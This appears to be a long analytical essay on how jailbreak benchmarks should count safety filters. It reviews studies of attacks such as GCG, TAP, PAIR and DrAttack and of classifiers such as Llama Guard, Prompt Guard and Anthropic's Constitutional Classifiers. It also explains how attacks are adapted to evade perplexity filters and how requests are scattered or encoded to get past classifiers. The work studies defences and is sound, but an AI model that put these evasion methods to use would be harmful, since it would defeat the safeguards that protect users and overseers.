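Premise 2 is false for many uses of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters, so an attack that a filter would have caught works as well as any other. OpenAI followed this reasoning in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. The open models it covers are intended for classifying content, not chat, but OpenAI tested their safety in chat because somebody could use them that way. Developers also can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

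For these models, even a bare-model score may overstate the protection. A user with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and then needs no jailbreak. Maple and colleagues exclude weight changes from their threat model, so a low score on their benchmark shows that prompts alone rarely work. That is useful for judging the risk from careless or unskilled users, but not from determined ones.

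The argument for bare-model scores also applies to hosted models, because a strong filter can hide a failure in the model behind it. This happened shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, describes its tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, SecureBio asked versions of the model with different safeguards to help evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders.

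| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, biological classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biological classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier models had refused every request on this test without the classifiers, so the 2.1% was a sharp change. In some cases the early version substituted harmless material before helping, but SecureBio points out that the same help could apply to dangerous material. OpenAI supplied the updated version a week after receiving the preliminary findings. A score for the whole system would have been 100% before and after the repair, so it would not have revealed the problem.

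The weakness would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers. SecureBio mentions that an attacker could jailbreak them, or the company could turn them off for customers with trusted access. In the second case, those customers would be using the model with only whatever other safeguards remain. These figures measure how often direct requests are refused, not how often jailbreaks succeed, but a jailbreak benchmark that scored only the full system would also miss a weakness in the model itself.

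Filters also change. Anthropic has adjusted the classifiers on its Claude Fable models since it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and it reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 needed a correction within two days because it had described only the initial version of one safeguard. A researcher who tested the service in its first week may have measured safeguards that are no longer in use.

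Those changes were public, but others have to be inferred. After Chao and colleagues released their attack prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, and they could only infer that OpenAI had probably patched its models against them. Some safeguards may be hard to notice even while operating. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic planned to subtly lower the quality of its answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. A tester who got a vague answer from such a service couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguard had interfered.

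This last argument is weaker than the other two. Companies update hosted models as well as filters, so a score for a hosted model also goes out of date. Mazeika and colleagues avoided closed models as judges for this reason. Dating each result, as JailbreakBench does, tells readers which period it describes but doesn't make an old result reproducible. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone can test the same copy again years later.

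### The case for scoring the system

Most people who attack a hosted service have no access to the bare model and must get past the company's safeguards. A success rate measured without those safeguards describes a product that neither they nor the people choosing a hosted service can use. Maple and colleagues want jailbreak benchmarks to inform deployment decisions, risk management and regulation, and for a hosted product all three depend on what the safeguards let through. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests hosted systems for much the same reason.

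Premise 2 is well supported for the leading hosted services, since both Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers alongside their models. Some of OpenAI's classifiers check a model's internal activations for signs of cyberabuse. The boundary between model and system is also unclear here, because these classifiers are separate from the model but can't work without its activations.

A system score still has to define a successful attack, and people can disagree about the definition. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got Fable 5 to provide useful information on topics including explosives and cybersecurity. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. The answers had reached the user, so the disagreement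 was about which answers the safeguards were supposed to stop. A judge that looks only at the text might count these answers as successful attacks, but a test of the classifiers would count only the harms that Anthropic designed the classifiers to prevent.

The same model can also be part of several systems. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, so the model's refusals depend partly on account monitoring. A tester with a new account and a customer with trusted access may therefore get different results from the same model on the same day. A system score therefore has to specify the product, account type, and date.

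### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. The developer can switch its own safeguards on and off, so it can measure the robustness of both the model alone and the deployed system, but the cards tend to report the model's result for some risks and the system's for others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model without production safeguards. The card says that this "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack", and that classifiers make it much harder to get harmful help from the actual product. It also warns that results for older models don't represent performance on real traffic, since the prompts came from attacker models trying to defeat them. Careful readers of these warnings should not take the score as an estimate of danger in use, so premise 1 doesn't hold for them.

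Other tests in the card were run with safeguards on. The security company Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards enabled against 1,810 prompt injection attacks. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests of how the model treats users under 18 also had the protections for that age group on.

For one set of tests, the card gives results with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. In these tests, OpenAI gave its models deliberately ambiguous instructions in simulated workplaces and measured how often they did something unintended, such as making an unauthorised purchase.

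| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy (the default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Although these were not jailbreaks and the policy is an instruction rather than a filter, the two rows are more informative together. The policy more than halved the older model's rate but made little difference to the newer one's. Someone who saw only the second row would know what users are likely to experience, but not how much of the older model's performance depended on the policy.

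Anthropic separates the model from the deployed system by product. It ran its standard safety evaluations, which concern how a model handles requests, on Claude Mythos 5.1. It discusses classifiers and their false positives under Claude Fable 5.1. It also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a claim about a product with its safeguards in place.

Scores for models and scores for deployed systems are easy to confuse when they aren't labeled. OpenAI reports, in its discussion of GPT-6 Astra's model layer, that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% happens to equal the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test. But OpenAI presents its figure as evidence of how the model itself refuses harmful requests from users. Gray Swan's figure comes from a version with safeguards.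 It covers attacks that plant instructions in material the model reads, and it counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts worked.

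## How success rates change when filters are added

Premise 3 of the argument for counting detection is that filters catch many benchmark attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate. Several groups have run the same attacks with and without filters. Their results support the premise fairly well for attacks built on familiar templates, but much less well for attacks that reword each request in ordinary prose. Some of the most striking figures measure something other than attack success.

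### What a pass rate counts

Xin and colleagues tested ten attacks on seven models, with GPT-4 as the judge. They used 417 harmful prompts from five older datasets, with near-duplicates removed. They tried six filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, GradSafe, InjecGuard (a small classifier designed to raise fewer false alarms) and o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model, which they asked whether a text described harmful behaviour).

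Attack success rates can fall sharply when a filter is added. The rewriting attack TAP had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% on Mistral-7B, but only 8% of its attempts got past Llama Guard, which checked both the prompt and the response.

That 8% is a pass rate, the share of all attempts that neither check flagged. It isn't a success rate, because it includes attempts that the model refused. Xin and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one that passes the filter and also satisfies the judge. Their main tables report how often attempts did each of these separately, as the pass rate and the ASR, but not how often an attempt did both.

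The pass rate can therefore be higher than the ASR. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, an attack called DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of fiction, got no harmful answers, but its pass rate against OpenAI's filter was 27%. Xin and colleagues colour cells red when the pass rate is above the ASR and green when it is below, and they take the prevalence of green as a sign that filters are effective. But the DeepInception cell is red even though the attack's undetected success rate there is zero.

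The same problem affects one of their conclusions about models. They found higher pass rates on the two Llama models, which resist most of the attacks, and suggest that the jailbreaks that work on these models are stealthier. A simpler explanation is that a refusal contains nothing for an output filter to flag. OpenAI's filter flagged 34% of Mistral's responses to TAP and 4% of Llama 2's, but TAP had succeeded on only 31% of goals with Llama 2.

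### Why the two rates can't be multiplied

The undetected success rate can't be calculated from the ASR and the pass rate alone. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts succeed and 50 go undetected. The number of undetected successes could be anywhere from 10, if all 40 failed attempts go undetected, to 50, if the filter flags every failed attempt. Multiplying the two rates gives 30%, which is correct only if the filter flags successful and failed attempts at the same rate.

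In general, if S is the ASR and U is the share of attempts that go undetected,

max(0, S + U − 1) ≤ undetected success rate ≤ min(S, U).

The table shows these bounds for some of Xin and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B. DrAttack splits the request into disguised parts, and CodeChameleon presents it as a coding task.

| Attack | ASR | Pass rate, OpenAI filter | Possible undetected success | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Possible undetected success |
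|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 26–28% | 8% | 6–8% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 12–18% | 9% | 3–9% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 29% | 0–29% | 26% | 0–26% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 64% | 6–42% | 20% | 0–20% |

The bounds for TAP are tight because nearly every attempt succeeded, so nearly every undetected attempt must have succeeded too. The headline contrast between 98% and 8% is therefore sound. For DrAttack, the published rates are consistent with a wide range, and Llama Guard could have stopped anywhere from about three in five successful attempts to all of them.

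To narrow this down, we need to know which attempts were both successful and undetected. Xin and colleagues show this in one chart, for four attacks on Mistral-7B and for input filters only. With Llama Guard checking DrAttack's prompts, 67% of attempts succeeded and 34% went undetected. The product is 23%, but only 15% did both. The filter flagged 78% of the successful attempts and 42% of the failed ones. A prompt that disguises the request too heavily may confuse the model as well as the filter, which would explain the pattern. (The chart's detection rate for this pair is 66%, against 58% in the main table, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

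Multiplying an attack's ASR by the share of its prompts that get past a filter can also underestimate its ASR with the filter in place. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models and measured the ASR under each of eight defences. TAP's ASR was 65% with no defence, and 67% of its prompts got past the original Llama Guard. Multiplying these gives 44%, but the measured ASR was 50%, because undetected attempts succeeded more often than detected ones.

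The choice of questions may explain this. Chu and colleagues' 160 questions cover 16 kinds of policy violation, including political campaigning and giving unqualified professional advice. The nine models answered 42% of the questions without a jailbreak. If models tend to answer the milder questions and filters tend to pass them, the attempts a filter misses will tend to be ones the model would have answered anyway.

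So a benchmark can't add detection to old results by looking up a filter's detection rate and multiplying. It needs goal-by-goal results from both tests, which anyone who runs both already has and can easily publish.

### What the filters did to harmless prompts

Prompt Guard has the highest detection rates in Xin and colleagues' tables, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. For most of the attacks, it flagged at least 94% of prompts, and often 100%.

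The table shows how the filters performed on the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts without any jailbreak applied. It also shows how long the filters took per sample in a separate test.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
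| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Prompt Guard's results in this study are therefore not evidence for premise 3, though the problem seems to lie more in the setup than in the filter. Prompt Guard gives separate scores for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Xin and colleagues added the two and applied a threshold of 0.99 to the sum. With this setup, it flagged 99% of TAP's prompts on Mistral. In Chu and colleagues' tests, it let through 90% of TAP's prompts, close to what Wang and colleagues found. The injection score probably responds to any text that reads like an instruction, as nearly all chatbot prompts do.

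This weakens Xin and colleagues' main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, because Prompt Guard would flag nearly any attack. But the finding still holds without Prompt Guard, since o3's pass rate was at most 9% for every attack on every model. Using o3 costs about a cent and takes about seven seconds per sample, and it raises false alarms on 14% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard is far faster and has fewer false alarms, but it let through a quarter of DrAttack's attempts on Mistral.

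Whether 6% or 14% is tolerable depends on the harmless prompts, which were hard to tell from harmful ones. One is a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades, paired with a harmful request for instructions on making a bomb. A few are arguably harmful themselves, such as a request for instructions on remotely accessing a cash machine. Most people rarely ask a chatbot such things, so the filters would flag a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. If attacks are rare, though, most of the alarms could still be false.

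The smaller differences in the table aren't reliable either. A chart in the same paper implies false-positive rates of 10% for Llama Guard and about 2% for GradSafe. The text gives the delays in milliseconds, not seconds, but seven milliseconds would be implausibly fast for a reasoning model. Some GPT-4o results are arithmetically impossible even in the published version. For one attack, OpenAI's filter supposedly flagged 76% of prompts, yet 39% of attempts passed both checks.

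### Which attacks survive

Filters lower some attacks' success rates by a larger proportion than others', so adding them can change which attack succeeds most often. Chu and colleagues' results show this most clearly. The table gives average ASRs for six of the attacks they tested. LAA adds a suffix, found by random search, to a prewritten template, and AutoDAN evolves new versions of human-written jailbreaks.

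| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |

LAA was the most successful attack on the bare models, but a single small classifier could stop it. With all the defences in place, LAA failed completely and DrAttack rose from sixth place among the 17 attacks to first. The first column therefore doesn't show which attack most threatens a filtered service.

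Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacks produce their prompts. LAA and AutoDAN start from a human-written jailbreak, so their prompts resemble one another and a classifier can learn the pattern. TAP, PAIR and DrAttack work from the request itself and produce more varied, natural text. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers give lower priority to attacks that only modify known jailbreaks. This recommendation is close to saying that detectable attacks should count for less, but it concerns research priorities rather than scoring.

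This result has two limitations. Chu and colleagues measured the defences by ASR and by the share of prompts that got through. Neither measure reflects false alarms, and a service running all eight defences might refuse many harmless requests. The models also answered many of the questions without a jailbreak, so some of the TAP and DrAttack attempts that still succeeded may involve fairly mild requests.

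A much larger comparison found the same broad pattern. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) implements 19 attacks and 12 defences, and tests the attacks against nine of the defences on 49 models. Most of these nine defences change the prompt, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding a reminder to behave responsibly, rather than detecting attacks. Overall, the defences reduced each model's ASR by about a third to a half.

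Paraphrasing reduced the average ASR of a random-search attack from 35% to 5%. But the ASR fell only from 20% to 15% for an attack that puts the request in the past tense, and from 8% to 7% for PAIR. This makes sense because paraphrasing destroys an optimised string but preserves the meaning of a reworded request. A perplexity filter stopped GCG entirely but left the ASR of random search at 35%.

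Shen and colleagues also found that some defences used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some reduced the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%, measured by how often another model preferred them. The perplexity filter preserved quality but barely lowered the average ASR. Paraphrasing had the lowest average ASR, about 4%, compared with 12% with no defence, and its drawbacks were moderate.

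The absolute rates in these studies aren't comparable. Xin and colleagues reported an undefended ASR of 98% for TAP on Mistral, while Chu and colleagues reported an average of 65% and Shen and colleagues an average of 9%. Shen and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write the attacks, and counted a response as a success only if the judge gave it the maximum score. Their judges also disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between three language-model judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.45, and a phrase-matching judge's agreement with each of them was at most 0.13. A difference of one or two points between defences could easily come from the choice of judge.

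Nearly all of these tests also used attacks that weren't designed to get past the filter. Even the attack that Xin and colleagues call "Adaptive", which is the same as LAA, adapts to the model and not to the filter. In one small test, they let TAP check its drafts against OpenAI's filter, and TAP's success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

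Two filters that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss 9% if their errors were independent. Real filters often miss the same attacks, so their combined miss rate is higher.

In Xin and colleagues' test of TAP on Mistral, Llama Guard flagged 87% of the prompts and 69% of the responses. If the two checks' mistakes had been independent, 4% of attempts would have passed both, but 8% did. With OpenAI's filter, 28% passed both, compared with the 19% expected if mistakes were independent. Its output check stopped almost no additional attempts, because it mostly flagged responses to prompts that the input check had already caught.

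The gap between predicted and measured shares is larger in Chu and colleagues' figures. Seven of their eight defences are filters. Multiplying the shares of TAP prompts that got past each filter predicts that 8% would get past all seven, but 23% did. For PAIR, the prediction is 5% and the measured share was 19%. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over nine models, but three of the seven filters are versions of Llama Guard, so they very likely miss some of the same prompts.

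A benchmark that reports detection has to test all of a system's filters together, because separate detection rates for each filter would make a layered system look safer than it is.

### Classifiers built for production

The filters so far are mostly general-purpose tools that researchers attached to small open models. A company can train filters for the harms it worries about most and set the thresholds using its own traffic, so its filters are a fairer test of what premise 3 calls "tolerable".

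*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters for prompts and responses. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used a language model to generate example conversations from it. They then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the response after every token and can stop it partway through.

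"Constitutional Classifiers" describes more than one version of its filters. To test the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. About 183 took part actively, for an estimated total of over 3,000 hours. None of them got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too many refusals for practical use.

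Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts with different parts of the system switched on. The ASR was 14% for the model with only its safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training had an ASR of 16%, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. These prompts would have ranked as weak attacks on a benchmark of models without filters, although the testers had written them to defeat a strong filter.

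The second version, meant to be practical, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics, and it covered only chemical weapons. The success rate fell from 86% to below 5% on types of jailbreak that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the share refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

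This is strong evidence for premise 3, with two qualifications. Refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the people most affected were those with a legitimate interest in the subject. Covering more subjects also led to more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the full range of weapons in the first version, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two ways past this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attacks scatter a request across a long, innocent-looking prompt. Others get the model to answer in coded language that looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Both rely on the two classifiers working separately, so the researchers replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt.

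This classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, a cheap classifier was put in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces those activations. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which partly keeps the layers from missing the same attacks.

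| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

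The refusal rates are very low, and the saving in compute is large. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before the new design. The two-stage version without the probe refused even less than the production version.

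The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. It counts serious vulnerabilities rather than successful answers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets at least six of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These are so rare that chance strongly affects the counts. If the production version were as vulnerable as the oldest system, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testing conditions also changed between systems. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, altered the rewards, and gave later testers practice questions with the grading criteria.

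Some attackers are also more capable than the paid testers. No one in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The ASR also depends on what researchers count as a blocked attack. In some of their tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues treated an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point during the response. They acknowledge that this may understate the ASR, since a user could read harmful material before the flag. In the 2025 tests, a software error briefly let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. Those responses would still have counted as caught in a detection rate.

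These classifiers give the best support for premise 3, but only for the subjects they cover. A typical jailbreak benchmark also includes requests for phishing emails, harassment and fraud. A classifier trained to recognise weapons-related material can't be expected to flag a phishing email, even if the jailbreak used to request it is familiar. For those requests, the relevant evidence is still the mixed results of general-purpose filters.

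## Whether attackers can adapt to a filter

Premise 4 of the argument for counting detection is that attackers cannot easily turn a caught attack into an uncaught one. Tests that replay old attacks can't confirm this, because nobody designed those attacks to get past the filter. The best evidence concerns gibberish attacks, because researchers have been building filters against them, and attacks against those filters, since 2023. Gibberish also looks like the easiest case for the premise. One might expect an attack that relies on strange text to stop working once the text has to look normal.

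### How a perplexity filter works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly those predictions matched the actual text. If the model gave the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₜ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) ÷ t).

This is the same as multiplying the probabilities, taking the t-th root and dividing 1 by the result. Suppose a phrase has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, the fourth root of that is about 0.22, and the perplexity is about 4.5. This is roughly the perplexity of choosing between four or five equally likely tokens at each step. If every token had a probability of 0.0001, as might happen with gibberish, the perplexity would be 10,000.

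Short texts can have surprisingly high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives examples calculated with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity nearly eightfold, to 1,045.

A filter can calculate one perplexity for the whole prompt or one for each short stretch of it, called a window. If a gibberish string of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 is attached to 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316. With 380 ordinary tokens instead, the figure falls to about 14, which looks like normal text. A windowed filter would still find a stretch with a perplexity of 10,000.

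This probably explains an apparent conflict between studies. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, a perplexity filter did nothing against LAA, which attaches a suffix to a long prewritten template. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a windowed filter on the same kind of attack, with the threshold set to flag about 1% of real users' harmless prompts. The filter caught every attack prompt on three of four models and 25% on the fourth.

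Even a windowed filter misses most jailbreaks. Across the twelve types of attack Tehabsim and colleagues tried, it caught an average of 9% to 17%, depending on the model. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports poor results against readable text, and warns that the filter can raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

### The filters of 2023

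Soon after researchers published GCG, the search method that produces gibberish suffixes, two groups proposed perplexity filters against it. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all the relevant ones above 200.

Some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts tested scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these outliers were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best simple threshold was almost exactly 1,000, which would have flagged the sentence containing "goodd".

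Alon and Kamfonas solved much of this problem by also considering the prompt's length. A GCG prompt is long because it contains a full request and a suffix, whereas the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity tend to be short. A small classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that perplexity was a good first tool against machine-generated suffixes but didn't help against human-written jailbreaks. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter, though they expected that setting up the search differently would produce lower perplexities.

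In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter against GCG prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in their dataset, so that the filter would react only to text the attack had added. When the filter measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens, it caught every GCG prompt on all five models.

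They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and had the search look for prompts that would both pass the filter and jailbreak the model. This mostly failed. As the search put more weight on evading the filter, the attack soon became less effective than asking the harmful question directly. The best variant jailbroke the model on 52% of goals, but only 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, so its undetected success rate was at most 32%.

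This surprised people who knew the research on images, where attackers had usually beaten such filters easily. Jain and colleagues suggested that searching for an attack is far slower in text because text changes only by whole tokens, while a picture can change by tiny amounts in any direction. They estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. They left open whether the filter was strong or the search methods of the time were weak.

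They also thought the filter was too imprecise to use alone, because the windowed version flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. They suggested running extra checks on flagged prompts instead of rejecting them.

They also proposed including the attacker's computing budget in the threat model. Every attacker has limited time and money, so a defence that makes an attack require much more of either has some value even if it doesn't stop the attack.

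### The same attacks after adaptation

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare attacks fairly. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, they set one limit on how unusual a prompt could be, adapted each attack to that limit, and recorded how much computation each one used.

Their filter doesn't use a neural network. It uses counts of word pairs (strictly, pairs of tokens) from a collection of text one trillion tokens long. The probability of a token depends only on the token before it:

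p(b after a) = number of times a is followed by b ÷ number of times a occurs.

If "thank" occurs a million times and "you" follows it 600,000 times, "you" has a probability of 0.6 after "thank". The filter uses these probabilities to calculate the perplexity of eight tokens at a time. Its threshold lets 99.9% of natural text through.

A filter based on counts of word pairs is the same whichever model is under attack, so benchmark results for different models are comparable. It is also easy to interpret, because a researcher can look up which word pairs made a prompt suspicious and where such pairs normally occur, for example in Reddit posts or code.

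The second measure is the total number of arithmetic operations the attack needs. An attack that succeeds on 80% of goals in a minute is more dangerous than one that takes a week to reach the same success rate.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for GCG and for the strongest attack in the comparison, a random-search attack from the same family as LAA.

| Attack | No filter | Original version, with filter | Adapted version, with filter |
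|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | about 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 0% | 24% |

The filter stopped the original attacks almost completely. When adapted to the filter, the random-search attack kept 92% of its original success rate and GCG kept 86%. The adapted random-search attack also did better than attacks that use a language model to write fluent prompts, although a filter that penalises unusual text should favour fluent prompts.

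Suppose a benchmark had scored the original versions with the filter on and counted each caught attack as a failure. The random-search attack would have fallen from first place to last, with a score near zero. A researcher might then have dropped it and concentrated on the fluent attacks. That would have been a serious mistake, because the discarded attack differed only slightly from the strongest one available. The low score would have reflected the original version, which didn't have to look natural because there was no filter to evade.

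So attacks struggled against perplexity filters in Jain and colleagues' 2023 study largely because their search methods were weak. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the filter in the 2023 study flagged about 9% of harmless prompts, while the word-pair filter flags about 0.1% of natural text. The later attackers therefore had a much looser limit to meet. Boreiko and colleagues found that a stricter threshold reduces the attacks' success. However, an operator can't tighten it very far, because the filter already raises false alarms on text in other languages.

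They also repeated the test with perplexity measured by a language model. The attack reached the same ASR against this better filter but needed more computation. A benchmark that reports only ASR would not show that increase.

The study doesn't show that attackers can get past every kind of filter. A classifier such as Prompt Guard, which stopped LAA completely in Chu and colleagues' tests, may still easily recognise an attack adapted to a perplexity filter. Testing whether an attack can be adapted to both at once would take a separate experiment.

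### Ten detectors for altered images

Research on image classifiers went through the same sequence some years earlier. After many failed attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly, researchers tried to build detectors that would at least notice the alteration. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

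- The attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- The attacker knows how the defender built and trained the detector, but has no access to the finished product.
- The attacker has complete access to the detector.

Two neural-network detectors trained on altered pictures caught about 98% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker with complete access succeeded every time and had to alter the pictures only 10% to 13% more than before. On small colour photographs, the same detectors had to flag 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of them.

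None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with complete access. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The least effective approach overall was to use another neural network as the detector, which is how most filters for language models work. Carlini and Wagner didn't find this surprising, since there is no obvious reason why an attacker who can fool one neural network couldn't fool a second.

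The best detector showed each picture to the classifier many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged the picture if the answers varied. On the colour photographs, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of it. It still caught 60% in the first attempt at an attack designed for it, which could have made the defence look fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why their attack was failing and redesigned it, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. Attacks on the photographs now needed about five times as much alteration, though people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner describe this detector as the only one "not completely broken".

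Their experience suggests caution about any failed attempt to adapt an attack, including the one from 2023. The attempt may have failed because the defence is strong or because the attack was badly designed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes distinguishing the two by slightly modifying the defended classifier so that a successful attack is certain to exist, then running the same attack on it. If the attack fails on this version too, it was too weak to support any claim about the original defence.

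### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the gap in difficulty between detecting an altered picture and labelling it correctly is smaller than it seems. Detection sounds much easier because the detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

The proof shows that anyone with a robust detector at distance ε can build a robust classifier at distance ε/2. A robust classifier at distance d correctly labels a picture and every altered version of it within distance d. A robust detector at distance d also labels the original picture correctly, but it may reject an altered version within that distance instead of labeling it correctly.

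The new classifier works as follows. It receives a picture z, which an attacker may have altered, and runs the detector on it.

1. If the detector gives a label, the classifier gives the same label.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and gives that picture's label.

Suppose z is an altered version of an original picture x, within ε/2 of it. The search will find a picture, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the picture's label must be right. If the detector accepted z in step 1, the label it gave z was right for the same reason.

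A similar argument works in the opposite direction, so the two tasks are equivalent apart from the factor of two in distance and the time the search takes. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

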